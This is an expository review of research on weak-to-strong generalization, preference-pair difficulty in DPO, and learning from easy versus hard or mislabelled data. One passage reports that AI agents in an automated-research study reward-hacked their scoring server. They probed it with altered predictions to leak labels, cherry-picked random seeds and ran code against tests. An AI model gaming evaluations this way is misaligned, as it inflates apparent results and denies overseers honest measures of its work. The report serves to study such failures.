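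*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the student comes to know the task, which none of the results above explains. It uses a simplified model in which learning a task means finding one direction in a space with very many dimensions. A random starting direction is almost unrelated to the right one, and in this setting a student that starts there fails to learn even from correct labels. Pre-training can bring the student close enough to the right direction for the useful part of the weak labels to outweigh their errors. The student then improves until the supervisor's consistent errors prevent further progress.

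They also tested real language models, using 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved at different stages of pre-training. Much smaller models, such as Pythia-1B, provided the labels, and the task was to predict which answers people or an AI judge considered more helpful or less harmful. The early copies, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Later copies did, and their performance then levelled off and fluctuated.

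How well a linear probe could recover the correct answer from a copy's activations predicted success better than the copy's pre-training loss did. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe performance explained about 90% of the variation in success. Some of this relationship may come from the design of the experiment, because each student was a frozen model with a new linear layer on top, and so used the same activations in much the same way as the probe.

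*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) considers a student whose internal features can change during training. In their model, pre-training has narrowed the possible features for each task to a small region without identifying the right one. Awano and Suzuki prove that weak labels can lead the student to the right feature, and that the number of training steps depends on the size of this region, not the size of the whole space. The result is a mathematical version of the claim that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has.

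In the same model, the student also keeps the features it uses for other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can erase those that resemble the target. This probably isn't an advantage of weak labels as such, because the two methods also differ in their data. In the proof, the student generates nearly all its own training examples within the relevant region, while ordinary fine-tuning uses examples from the whole space.

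### Examples with easy and hard patterns

Pre-training may explain why a student can recognize a difficult pattern, but the student must still learn what the pattern means for the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) argue that it learns this from examples containing both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard one, which only the student can use.

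Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, and the supervisor recognizes words like "awful" but not sarcasm. It will correctly label a sarcastic review that contains the word "awful". The student has to learn about sarcasm from reviews like this, because the supervisor's labels are close to useless on sarcastic reviews with no obvious words. Once the student has learned that sarcasm tends to come with the label "negative", it can classify those reviews too.

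Shin and colleagues call the share of such examples the overlap density. In their synthetic experiments, a student with very few overlapping examples struggled to learn the hard pattern and sometimes got worse at the easy one. As the share rose, the student improved quickly and eventually came close to a model trained on correct labels. Adding overlapping examples had little effect on the supervisor's own accuracy.

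Shin and colleagues also proved a bound on the student's error for examples with only the hard pattern. The bound holds if these examples are close enough to the overlapping ones for what the student learns to carry over, and if the student gives similar answers to similar examples. Real data doesn't come divided into easy and hard patterns, so they developed a way to estimate which examples overlap. They treat examples on which the supervisor has low confidence as having only the hard pattern. Among the rest, they count those most similar to these hard-only examples as overlapping. On real datasets, more overlap was associated with better transfer.

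A dataset that the supervisor labels very accurately may be less useful as training data than one on which it makes more mistakes, if the accurate labels are all on easy examples.

### Methods found by AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI agents can find better ways to train on weak labels. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

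They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a rough direction to start from, and the agents could share findings and code. They proposed methods, ran experiments, and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The best PGR was 0.97, after five days, 800 agent-hours, and about $18,000. The agents spent far more hours on the problem than two people could have in seven days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary published in April, reports that without assigned directions, agents soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human result.

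Many of the agents' methods relied heavily on knowledge already in the student. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's activations for a direction that gave consistent verdicts when the two answers were swapped. The search used no labels, so it could not determine which end of the direction meant "better". The method chose the end that matched the supervisor's labels on most examples. It then fine-tuned the student on those labels, giving more weight to examples where the direction and the label matched, and adjusted the student further to make its verdicts confident and consistent.

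Another method estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong on each example, corrected the labels accordingly, and reached a PGR of 0.78. A third, which Wen and colleagues call "Overlap Density", selected training examples and reached 0.75. They give it as an example of an idea that seems alien, although Shin and colleagues had used the same name for a related idea in 2024.

The methods transferred only partly to other tasks. The researchers applied two of them to checking mathematics and computer code, adjusting their settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. This second method relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for code.

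The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. In mathematics, one agent could ignore the supervisor because the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs against tests to see which worked. Some trained many versions of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that scored highest by chance. Others changed their prediction for a single test example and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, and new ones appeared after they tried to patch the environment. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified these entries.

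Even without the hacks, the PGR of 0.97 calls for some caution, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and the server used correct labels to calculate every score. The students did not train on those labels, but the agents used the scores to decide which methods to keep. Agents working on a task that nobody can label correctly would have no such scores to guide them. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the methods work, though the researchers tuned the settings there too.

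Wen and colleagues also tried the method that reached a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about helpfulness. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the problem was that they drew out the model's own preferences by asking only for a single "A" or "B", without any reasoning. Because they tried just one method, this is weak evidence that the approach fails on large models, but there is no evidence yet that it works on them.

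### From model pairs to people

Burns and colleagues listed two main differences between a small model supervising a large one and people supervising a system more capable than they are. Both differences could make the paper's results too optimistic.

Future models may be much better at imitating their supervisors than the students in these experiments were. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a very capable one will probably be good at predicting what a person would say, including mistakes. The students had no comparable practice in predicting the mistakes of small models. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's label to every question, so that the student only had to copy it. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8. A real system would not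 usually be given the supervisor's label, but the test shows how much the ordinary results depend on imitation being difficult.

The second difference is that the student may have seen the task done well during pre-training. For example, its training text contains many correct answers to simple science questions, but it would contain few examples of work beyond human ability. Knowledge of how to do such work might be harder to bring out.

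Burns and colleagues tested this on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the student was built on DINO, which learns from images without category labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling (a PGR of about 0.42). A weak supervisor can therefore bring out knowledge that the student learned without category labels, although the categories in this test were ones that people can recognize.

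Wen and colleagues tried to reduce the same problem by using tasks that a model could not solve from memorized pre-training data alone. Most of the existing methods they tuned had a PGR of only about 0.2, which suggests that the higher figures on familiar language tasks should not be taken as typical.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds that people may have to judge material that is unfamiliar as well as complex, which would make their supervision even weaker. Its method trains the student with several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, which was not identified in advance. However, Li and Cai's examples suggest that no method of this kind can work in every case without some correct labels.

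Human supervisors could provide more direct evidence. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest models and checking whether the results look similar. The labels would contain real human mistakes, but adults would know the correct answers, so they could measure how much performance the model had recovered.

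## Preference data that is too hard for the labeller or the learner

Burns and colleagues found that weak labels worked worst for preference pairs, where PGR was usually about 0.1. A preference pair can be too hard for the labeller, the learner or both.

### Small models as labellers

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) tested OPT-125M, a very small model released in 2022, as a labeller. They trained it on part of a public dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They then used it to label the remaining pairs and trained larger models on those labels with DPO.

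The small model agreed with the crowd workers only 60.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters trained on its labels did about as well as copies trained on the human labels, and sometimes better, according to a separate reward model that scored their replies. This result differs from that of Burns and colleagues partly because they checked how often a trained reward model agreed with people's choices, while Tao and Li scored the replies that the student wrote. Tao and Li argue that people's choices are too noisy for agreement with them to be a good test.

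Larger labellers brought little improvement. Labels from OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B led to nearly the same results, and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than OPT-125M. But OPT-125M had been trained on the same crowd workers' choices, while GPT-4 was only prompted, so this comparison may mostly show the value of training on those workers' preferences.

The small model disagreed with the crowd workers mainly when the two answers were similar in quality. Where they agreed, the reward model scored the chosen answer 2.27 points above the other on average. Where they disagreed, the small model's choice scored 0.36 points lower on average, though it scored higher in 44.3% of pairs. Tao and Li also had GPT-4 judge 100 pairs of each kind ten times each, and measured the share of verdicts that matched the majority for that pair. This share averaged 0.84 where the small model and the crowd workers agreed and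 0.66 where they disagreed. Coin tosses would average about 0.62, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on the disputed pairs.

This is what the standard model of preference data, the Bradley–Terry model, would predict. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

which is the Rasch formula with the scores of two answers in place of ability and difficulty. If the scores differ by 2, the labeller picks the better answer 88% of the time. If they differ by 0.2, it does so 55% of the time.

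A wrong label on a close pair does little harm, because the two answers are about equally good. That probably explains much of the success of weak labellers on everyday conversation. A wrong label would do more harm if two long programs looked alike to the labeller but one had a serious hidden flaw.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) extended this work to newer models. Increasing the labeller's size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised its average agreement with people only from 62.5% to 65.7%. The training method mattered more. Small labellers trained with Tao and Li's method averaged 54.9% agreement, while those trained to output one score per answer averaged 64.8%.

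One comparison gives some reason for caution about all these results. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, an OPT-125M labeller trained with the older method agreed with people 52.1% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter student trained on such labels still did about as well as one trained on human labels. A reward model preferred the first student's replies to those from before preference training 56.7% of the time, and the second's 56.9% of the time. Labels that match people's choices barely more often than chance can't contain much information about what people want, so the tie may only show that neither set of labels changed the student much.

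Labels were more useful when the labeller was confident, meaning that it gave the two answers very different scores. Training on only the most confident 30% of labels raised OPT-1.3B's average on the same measure from 66.7% to 70.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 60.8% to 66.9%. Since the best cutoff varied between datasets, Afzali and colleagues developed a method that keeps every pair and weights it by 2P − 1, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the labeller's choice. A score difference of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.10, and a difference of 3 gets 0.91.

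They also report that confident weak labels beat human labels, but this is less certain. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the most confident weak labels gave 67.7%, which is higher than one result for OPT-1.3B with human labels on the combined data (64.4%) but lower than another (71.5%).

Preference data can also be built without a labeller. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines datasets in which two models answer each prompt and the larger model's answer automatically counts as better. No one has to judge a close pair, but the label is wrong whenever the smaller model writes the better answer.

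### What DPO does with a pair

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before preference training, the reference model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻,

margin = β × [log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))]

loss = −log σ(margin)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

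At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 20 times as probable and the rejected answer half as probable, the margin rises to 0.1 × log 40, or 0.37, and the loss falls to 0.53. If training had favoured the rejected answer by the same amount instead, the margin would be −0.37 and the loss would be 0.89.

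The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If the preferred answer became half as probable and the rejected one an eightieth as probable, the loss would still be 0.53, even though the model would be less likely to write either answer. Researchers call this fall in both probabilities "likelihood displacement".

Pairs that the model gets wrong also have more influence on training. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.41 for the pair in the example and would be 0.59 if the model had learned the opposite preference. This usefully focuses training on the model's errors when the label is correct, but it may do harm when the label is wrong or the model can't learn the distinction.

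### Removing the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by its validation loss, the DPO loss of a model that has not trained on that pair. They split a dataset into random halves, trained a model on each half, and calculated its loss on every pair in the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. The resulting ranking closely matched one from a measure that takes more compute, the training step at which a model starts to reliably favour the preferred answer (correlations of about 0.93).

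Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the pairs with the lowest validation losses. They kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs labelled from GPT-4's scores. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 25.3% for Llama-3-8B, against 15.5% with plain DPO on all the data, and 28.9% for Mistral-7B, against 12.5%. The paper gives the improvement as 9–16%, meaning percentage points.

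Some of the gain came from longer answers, which judges tend to favour. Corrected for length, the improvements were 6.7 and 12.0 points. The easy pairs worked about as well in random order as they did sorted from easy to hard.

Mistral-7B, however, did worse at mathematics with Selective DPO than with plain DPO, scoring 14.5% instead of 30.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to correct answers in the wrong format and partly to the removal of mathematical pairs, many of which were hard. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6%.

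The best share of the data to keep rose with model size. Gao and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models on a smaller dataset, Argilla-7k, and fitted a curve to each model's performance as they added harder pairs. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. They attribute this pattern to the larger models' greater capacity.

A weaker model can help choose the data. A 7B model benefited moderately from training on preference pairs ordered by their difficulty for a 3B model, though slightly less than from pairs ordered by their difficulty for the 7B model itself.

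### Errors, ambiguity or limited capacity

A pair with a wrong label will also have a high validation loss, because a model that has learned the right preference will favour the other response. Such labels are common. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that, in most task categories of open DPO datasets, a separate reward model scored the rejected response higher in a noticeable share of pairs.

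Gao and colleagues therefore reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs and trained Mistral-7B again. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs. If most of the labels had been wrong, reversing them should have helped, so mislabelling is unlikely to be the main cause. But the test can't rule out a substantial minority of errors, because if 30% of the labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong.

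In a more selective test, they reversed only the labels that a reward model flagged as mistaken. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by just 0.6 points for Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Llama-3-8B. These small gains are better evidence against mislabelling as the explanation, if the reward model could find the errors.

The examples printed by Gao and colleagues suggest that performance fell on harder pairs for more than one reason. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance began to fall, the labels were right but the tasks were demanding, such as adding two very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the hardest pairs, Gao and colleagues thought some labels were probably wrong. For example, one prompt asked only for punctuation, but the "preferred" answer added a long description of the Alaskan coast.

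Ambiguity is another possible cause. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the most similar scores formed a near-tie. Adding the near-ties to the training data made plain DPO worse but did not harm two modified versions that allow ties. If the two answers in a pair are equally likely to win, the ideal DPO model keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities, so near-ties keep the trained model close to the reference model.

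People can also disagree about which answer is better. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) observes that opposite labels on the same pair partly cancel in the DPO loss. The model learns the majority's preference and moves further from the minority's as training continues.

Researchers agree less on how much harm close pairs do. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that close pairs were the least useful for DPO but never made a model worse than it was before preference training.

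Ambiguity alone doesn't explain the results of Gao and colleagues very well. They scored both answers in each pair with GPT-4 and with a reward model, and the score gaps overlapped heavily between easy and hard pairs. Many pairs with high validation losses were therefore not especially close. The rise from 64% to 81% also suggests that capacity matters, since a larger model can't correct a wrong label or create a difference between two equal answers. But this evidence comes from three models in one family and one small dataset, and larger models may just be less affected by bad data.

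*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) is harder to reconcile with this account. Plain DPO trained on only the hardest 10% of pairs usually did as well as DPO trained on the full dataset, or better. On UltraFeedback, which Gao and colleagues also used, the hardest 10% gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 19.5%, against 16.8% for the full dataset. A random 10% gave 17.5%, so some of the gain came from using less data.

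Qi and colleagues ranked the pairs by margin, which is nearly the same measure as validation loss because the DPO loss falls steadily as the margin rises. But Gao and colleagues calculated their measure with models of the same kind as the student, while Qi and colleagues used a separate model that had already been through preference training. A pair that was hard for that model may have been easy enough for the student to learn, which would fit the idea that difficulty is relative. However, Qi and colleagues also trained the same student on 10% of the UltraFeedback pairs, chosen by a method they credit to Gao and colleagues, and the win rate was only 15.7%, lower than for a random 10%. This isn't quite a fair test, because Gao and colleagues kept half of that dataset and found that keeping too little also hurts performance, so the conflict is unresolved.

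The loss function may also be part of the problem. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that a model can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible DPO loss and still rank pairs wrongly, because a neural network gives similar scores to similar answers. If its scores for two near-synonyms can differ by at most 0.01, correcting a wrong ranking lowers the loss only from 0.698 to 0.688, which gives training very little signal to correct it.

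Requiring a minimum margin solves this, but a large fixed margin would force the model to treat answers that mean the same thing as different. Mohri and Zhong instead scale the required margin to how much the answers differ in meaning. In a direct comparison, their method won 58.5% of the time. They also show that the loss used in DPO gives weaker guarantees than some alternatives when a model's capacity is limited. A pair could therefore be too hard for a model under one loss but manageable under another, so capacity and the loss function are not entirely separate explanations.

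### Training differently on hard pairs

If the loss function is partly responsible for the trouble with hard pairs, discarding them may be wasteful. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first trained Llama-3-8B with plain DPO on UltraFeedback pairs at three levels of difficulty, using 5,000 pairs for each level. They measured difficulty by the gap between the ratings a language model had given the two answers, with a smaller gap meaning a harder pair. Llama-3-8B did best after training on the easy pairs and worst after training on the hard ones.

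Their method, MixDPO, has two stages. The model first trains with DPO on the easier pairs, in order of increasing difficulty. It then trains on the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5, about an eighth of the data, but with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This uses only the preferred answer, and for an answer of T tokens the loss is

loss = −(1/T) × sum of log π(token)

The loss falls only when the preferred answer becomes more probable, so this fine-tuning stage avoids likelihood displacement. A weak labeller should also do less harm here than in DPO, because the preferred answer only has to be good, not better than the other one. If two good answers are nearly equal, it matters little for fine-tuning which one the labeller picks.

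The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B from Pang and colleagues, who used a newer judge model than Gao and colleagues did.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Plain DPO | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% |
| MixDPO | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| MixDPO with the hardest tenth and the next-hardest tenth exchanged | 30.3% | 8.7% |
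| MixDPO with a threshold of 1 | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| MixDPO with a threshold of 1.5 | 2.6% | 3.8% |

Selective DPO again had a much higher win rate than plain DPO, but its advantage disappeared after the correction for length, which weakens the case for simply removing hard pairs. MixDPO improved the win rate both before and after the correction, and did the same for Mistral-7B. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model, Llama-3-8B did worse with MixDPO than with plain DPO (16.6% against 20.4%).

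MixDPO's gain over Selective DPO seems to depend on using supervised fine-tuning for the hardest pairs, rather than just ending with fine-tuning on any pairs. Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so that the hardest pairs went through DPO and somewhat easier ones through fine-tuning. MixDPO then did no better than Selective DPO. The swap changed both stages at once, however, so the effect of either change alone is unclear.

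It is less clear that likelihood displacement is the reason. Pang and colleagues tried three existing changes to the DPO loss that target it, and all three did worse than plain DPO, with length-corrected win rates between 4.3% and 4.6%. Another possible reason is that the labels on these pairs are almost arbitrary. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose answers had identical ratings, its win rate fell from 10.2% to between 6% and 8%. Mistral-7B improved slightly in the same test.

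MixDPO is also sensitive to how many pairs count as hard. With a threshold of 1.5, half of the data went to fine-tuning, and Llama-3-8B had a lower win rate than before preference training. Fine-tuning on every preferred answer in the dataset, without DPO, gave an even lower win rate of 1.7%. Many of the preferred answers are evidently better than their alternatives but not good enough to imitate.

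## Poor labels on hard tasks compared with good labels on easy ones

A supervisor who is reliable only on easier tasks has to choose which tasks to label. Suppose a tutor can solve school algebra problems but gets most competition problems wrong. She could write solutions to the competition problems her student will face, though many of her solutions would contain errors. Or she could write correct solutions to the algebra problems and hope for easy-to-hard generalization, which is improvement on hard tasks after training only on easier ones.

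### The case for easy data

In 2024, the evidence mostly favoured easy data. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models either easy or hard examples with correct labels, then tested them on hard questions. They calculated the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The three scores in SGR are the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, after training on hard examples, and with no examples. If a model gets 50% of college questions right with no examples, 60% after training on college questions and 58% after training on high-school questions, the SGR is 80%. PGR uses the weak supervisor's score as its baseline instead of the model's score with no examples.

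For Llama-2-70B, the SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. On school science questions and college science and mathematics questions, easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones. The models needed only eight or ten examples in the prompt, or 160 for fine-tuning. Ten examples can't teach a model college physics, whatever their level, so easy and hard examples probably both just brought out what the model already knew. A very wide gap in difficulty did lower the SGR, which fell from 74% to 57% on college questions when the examples were third-grade science questions instead of eighth-grade ones.

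Hase and colleagues then added wrong labels, assuming that a labeller is wrong twice as often on college questions as on high-school ones. Once the error rates reached 10% for high-school questions and 20% for college questions, training on the high-school questions gave better results, even on a test of college questions. An error rate of 20% is realistic for difficult material, since experts are right at most 72% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

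Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used labels on easy problems to train both a solver and a judge. They treated levels 1 to 3 of the MATH benchmark as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. On a test covering all five levels, a 34-billion-parameter solver trained only on easy problems scored 32.2%, while one trained on all levels scored 35.4%. The judge was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. A step in a hard solution, such as factoring an expression, often resembles a step in an easy one, so a judge might recognize a good step in a solution it couldn't have found itself.

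When the judge weighted the votes among 1,024 answers from a 34B solver, accuracy reached 52.5%, compared with at most 46.0% for a plain majority vote among 256 answers. The advantage over plain voting was larger on the hard problems. A similar method worked for code, where a judge trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs, raising the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%.

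The judge was less useful for training. Reinforcement learning with its scores raised a 7B model's accuracy from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. But nearly all of this gain was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which means the model solved about three more.

Later reinforcement learning experiments found larger gains on hard tasks from training on easy tasks with correct rewards. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5B model solved 29.0% of level 4 MATH problems after training on levels 1 to 3, but only 12.5% after training on all five levels. Training on a random sample of the full data, the same size as the easy set, also gave worse results than training on the easy set, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The small model probably solved the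 hardest problems too rarely to learn from them. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), a 7B model that trained on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, improved by 60.1 points on the hard ones. It probably improved this much because it learned how to use the shop, which easy and hard tasks both require.

### Wrong answers with mostly correct steps

He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, directly compared poor labels on hard tasks with good labels on easier ones, and found that training on the hard tasks worked better. They took 42,274 hard mathematics problems with correct solutions from existing collections of exam and competition problems. GPT-4o-mini split each problem into easier subtasks and took their solutions from the original solution. They then replaced some of the correct solutions in both the hard set and the subtask set with wrong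 ones, in steps of 10% from none to all, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on every version.

A model trained on solutions to hard tasks did better than one trained on solutions to easier subtasks, even though 90% of the hard-task solutions had wrong final answers, compared with 10% of the subtask solutions. The difference was about 11 points on MATH and 17 on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. On several tests, the mostly wrong hard-task solutions also beat subtask solutions with no errors. The share of wrong answers mattered surprisingly little. On MATH, models trained on the best and worst versions of the hard-task data scored 4.6 points apart, compared with 9.4 for the subtask data.

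This is possible because a solution with a wrong final answer can still be mostly right. For example, the competition problem solution that gives 118 as its answer is correct until the last step, which counts the shared point twice. A model trained on this solution learns from far more correct steps than incorrect ones.

He and colleagues measure this with the step-wise error rate, the average share of a solution's steps that are wrong. A step counts as wrong if it is illogical or irrelevant, but not if it correctly uses a wrong number from an earlier step. Wrong solutions to the hard problems averaged 1.36 wrong steps out of about 13, while those to the subtasks averaged 1.14 out of about 6, which is a larger share.

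To see whether this matters, He and colleagues had several other models write solutions to the hard problems. The table shows three of these teacher models. In each case, the training data also included subtask solutions with a 10% error rate.

| Teacher | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps in its wrong solutions | Student's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 11.7% | 46.8% |
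| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 82% | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| Command-R (March 2024) | About 90% | 62.6% | 24.6% |

The teachers had similar shares of wrong final answers, but their students scored very differently. He and colleagues report gaps of up to 30 points on MATH between students whose teachers had the same share of wrong answers. A student trained on subtask solutions alone scored about 34%, so adding hard solutions from either of the two weaker teachers seems to have made the student worse. On four of the five tests, training on only the Command-R solutions in the table also gave worse results than training on only the subtasks. The tutor should therefore label the competition problems if she tends to make one slip in a long solution, and the algebra problems if she doesn't know how to begin the competition ones.

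There are several reasons not to take the 11-point advantage at face value:

- The teachers were not weak compared with the student. GPT-4o-mini is more capable than Llama-3-8B, so the experiment resembles distillation from a teacher that makes mistakes.
- The 90% figure is somewhat too high. In a manual check of 60 supposedly wrong hard solutions, six failed the check, mostly because they were actually correct. The remaining 10% of the data was also about 4,200 correct solutions from curated sources, which a weak supervisor could not have written.
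- The student had already trained on about 164,000 easier problems, so the subtasks may have had little left to teach it.
- The hard solutions were longer. Judging by the average lengths, they contained about 550,000 steps in total, against 400,000 for the subtasks.

The step-wise error rates also come from only 60 solutions per teacher, and the teachers differ in more than their errors. For example, one teacher's style may be easier for a student to learn from. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, argue that a familiar style can matter as much as correctness. They found that small models often did better when fine-tuned on a larger model's solutions, all of which ended in a wrong answer, than on correct solutions written by people. Rewriting the human solutions in a language model's style also made them better training data.

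Correctness still mattered a lot in one of the tests, Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Students reached 34% to 38% accuracy after training on correct solutions and only 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones.

More recent work mostly supports the claim that wrong solutions can be useful. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, then trained models on either the 22,222 correct solutions or the 25,778 wrong ones. Training on the wrong solutions gave 94.7% of the improvement in mathematics that training on the correct ones did. It even helped models solve the same problems that those solutions had answered incorrectly. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of the training problems before training, 36.4% after training on correct solutions, and 34.6% after training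 on wrong ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned how to reason at length, rather than particular facts or answers.

That explanation also supports using easy data, since an easy problem can demonstrate careful reasoning too. Yu and colleagues found that models improved on new problems after training only on ones they could already solve.

Training on wrong solutions may help partly because many of them are attempts at hard problems, so discarding them removes much of the hard material. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, while one trained on only the 421 correct solutions scored 43.3%. Filtering had removed many of the long attempts at difficult problems. But the unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, and the difference in scores is only two questions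 on a 30-question exam.

*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports the opposite result. When half of the training solutions led to wrong answers, accuracy fell by 12.0 points for short solutions and 12.8 points for solutions from a 27B model. Wrong solutions may therefore be harmful even when a fairly capable model has written them.

None of this helps when a label has no steps. If the supervisor only marks an answer "A" or "B", or a program "safe" or "unsafe", a wrong label contains nothing correct for the student to learn. Hase and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to compare the effect of errors on hard and easy data, which may be why errors did more damage to the hard data in their experiment.

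### Using both kinds of data

The tutor could also label both hard tasks and subtasks. He et al. combined hard-task solutions with subtask solutions at seven pairings of error rates. Every combination had a higher average score over the five tests than the same hard-task solutions alone, by between 0.6 and 2.4 points. With errors in 50% of the hard data and 10% of the subtask data, the average was 36.0%, against 35.4% for the hard data alone. Training twice as long on the hard data gave 33.0%, and adding rephrased copies of it gave 34.6%, so the subtasks helped in a way that repeating the hard data did not.

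These gains are small compared with the other fluctuations in the results. For example, hard data with 50% errors scored 2.5 points higher than hard data with 20% errors, though the extra errors are unlikely to have helped.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) gives some further support for training on a mixture of difficulties. In its experiments, a student wrote its own answers and learned from a teacher's feedback on them. Training on school-level word problems and training on extremely hard problems both helped, with final averages within two points of each other. A broader mixture generally did better than either.

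### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

The experiments so far divide tasks into two or three levels of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues used the Rasch model to sort the questions in six datasets into ten groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, then tested each on the other nine groups. The training labels were correct, so any failure came from the difference in difficulty.

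Gains were largest between neighbouring groups and shrank as the gap widened. Across wide gaps, models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct improved on other easy questions after training on the easiest group, but quickly got worse on questions from the harder half. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On BIG-Bench Hard, models trained on the hardest groups did worse on the easiest.

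On school science questions, almost no combination of groups made much difference. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved across a fairly wide range of difficulty, but the Llama models mostly did not.

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalization because they relied on human judgments of difficulty. If those judgments poorly predict what is hard for a model, an "easy" training set and a "hard" test set will overlap in difficulty. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It fell into the hardest group, and both Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B got it wrong. A postgraduate question about depositing thin films fell into the easiest group. A model trained on third-grade questions may therefore have already seen some that are hard for it.

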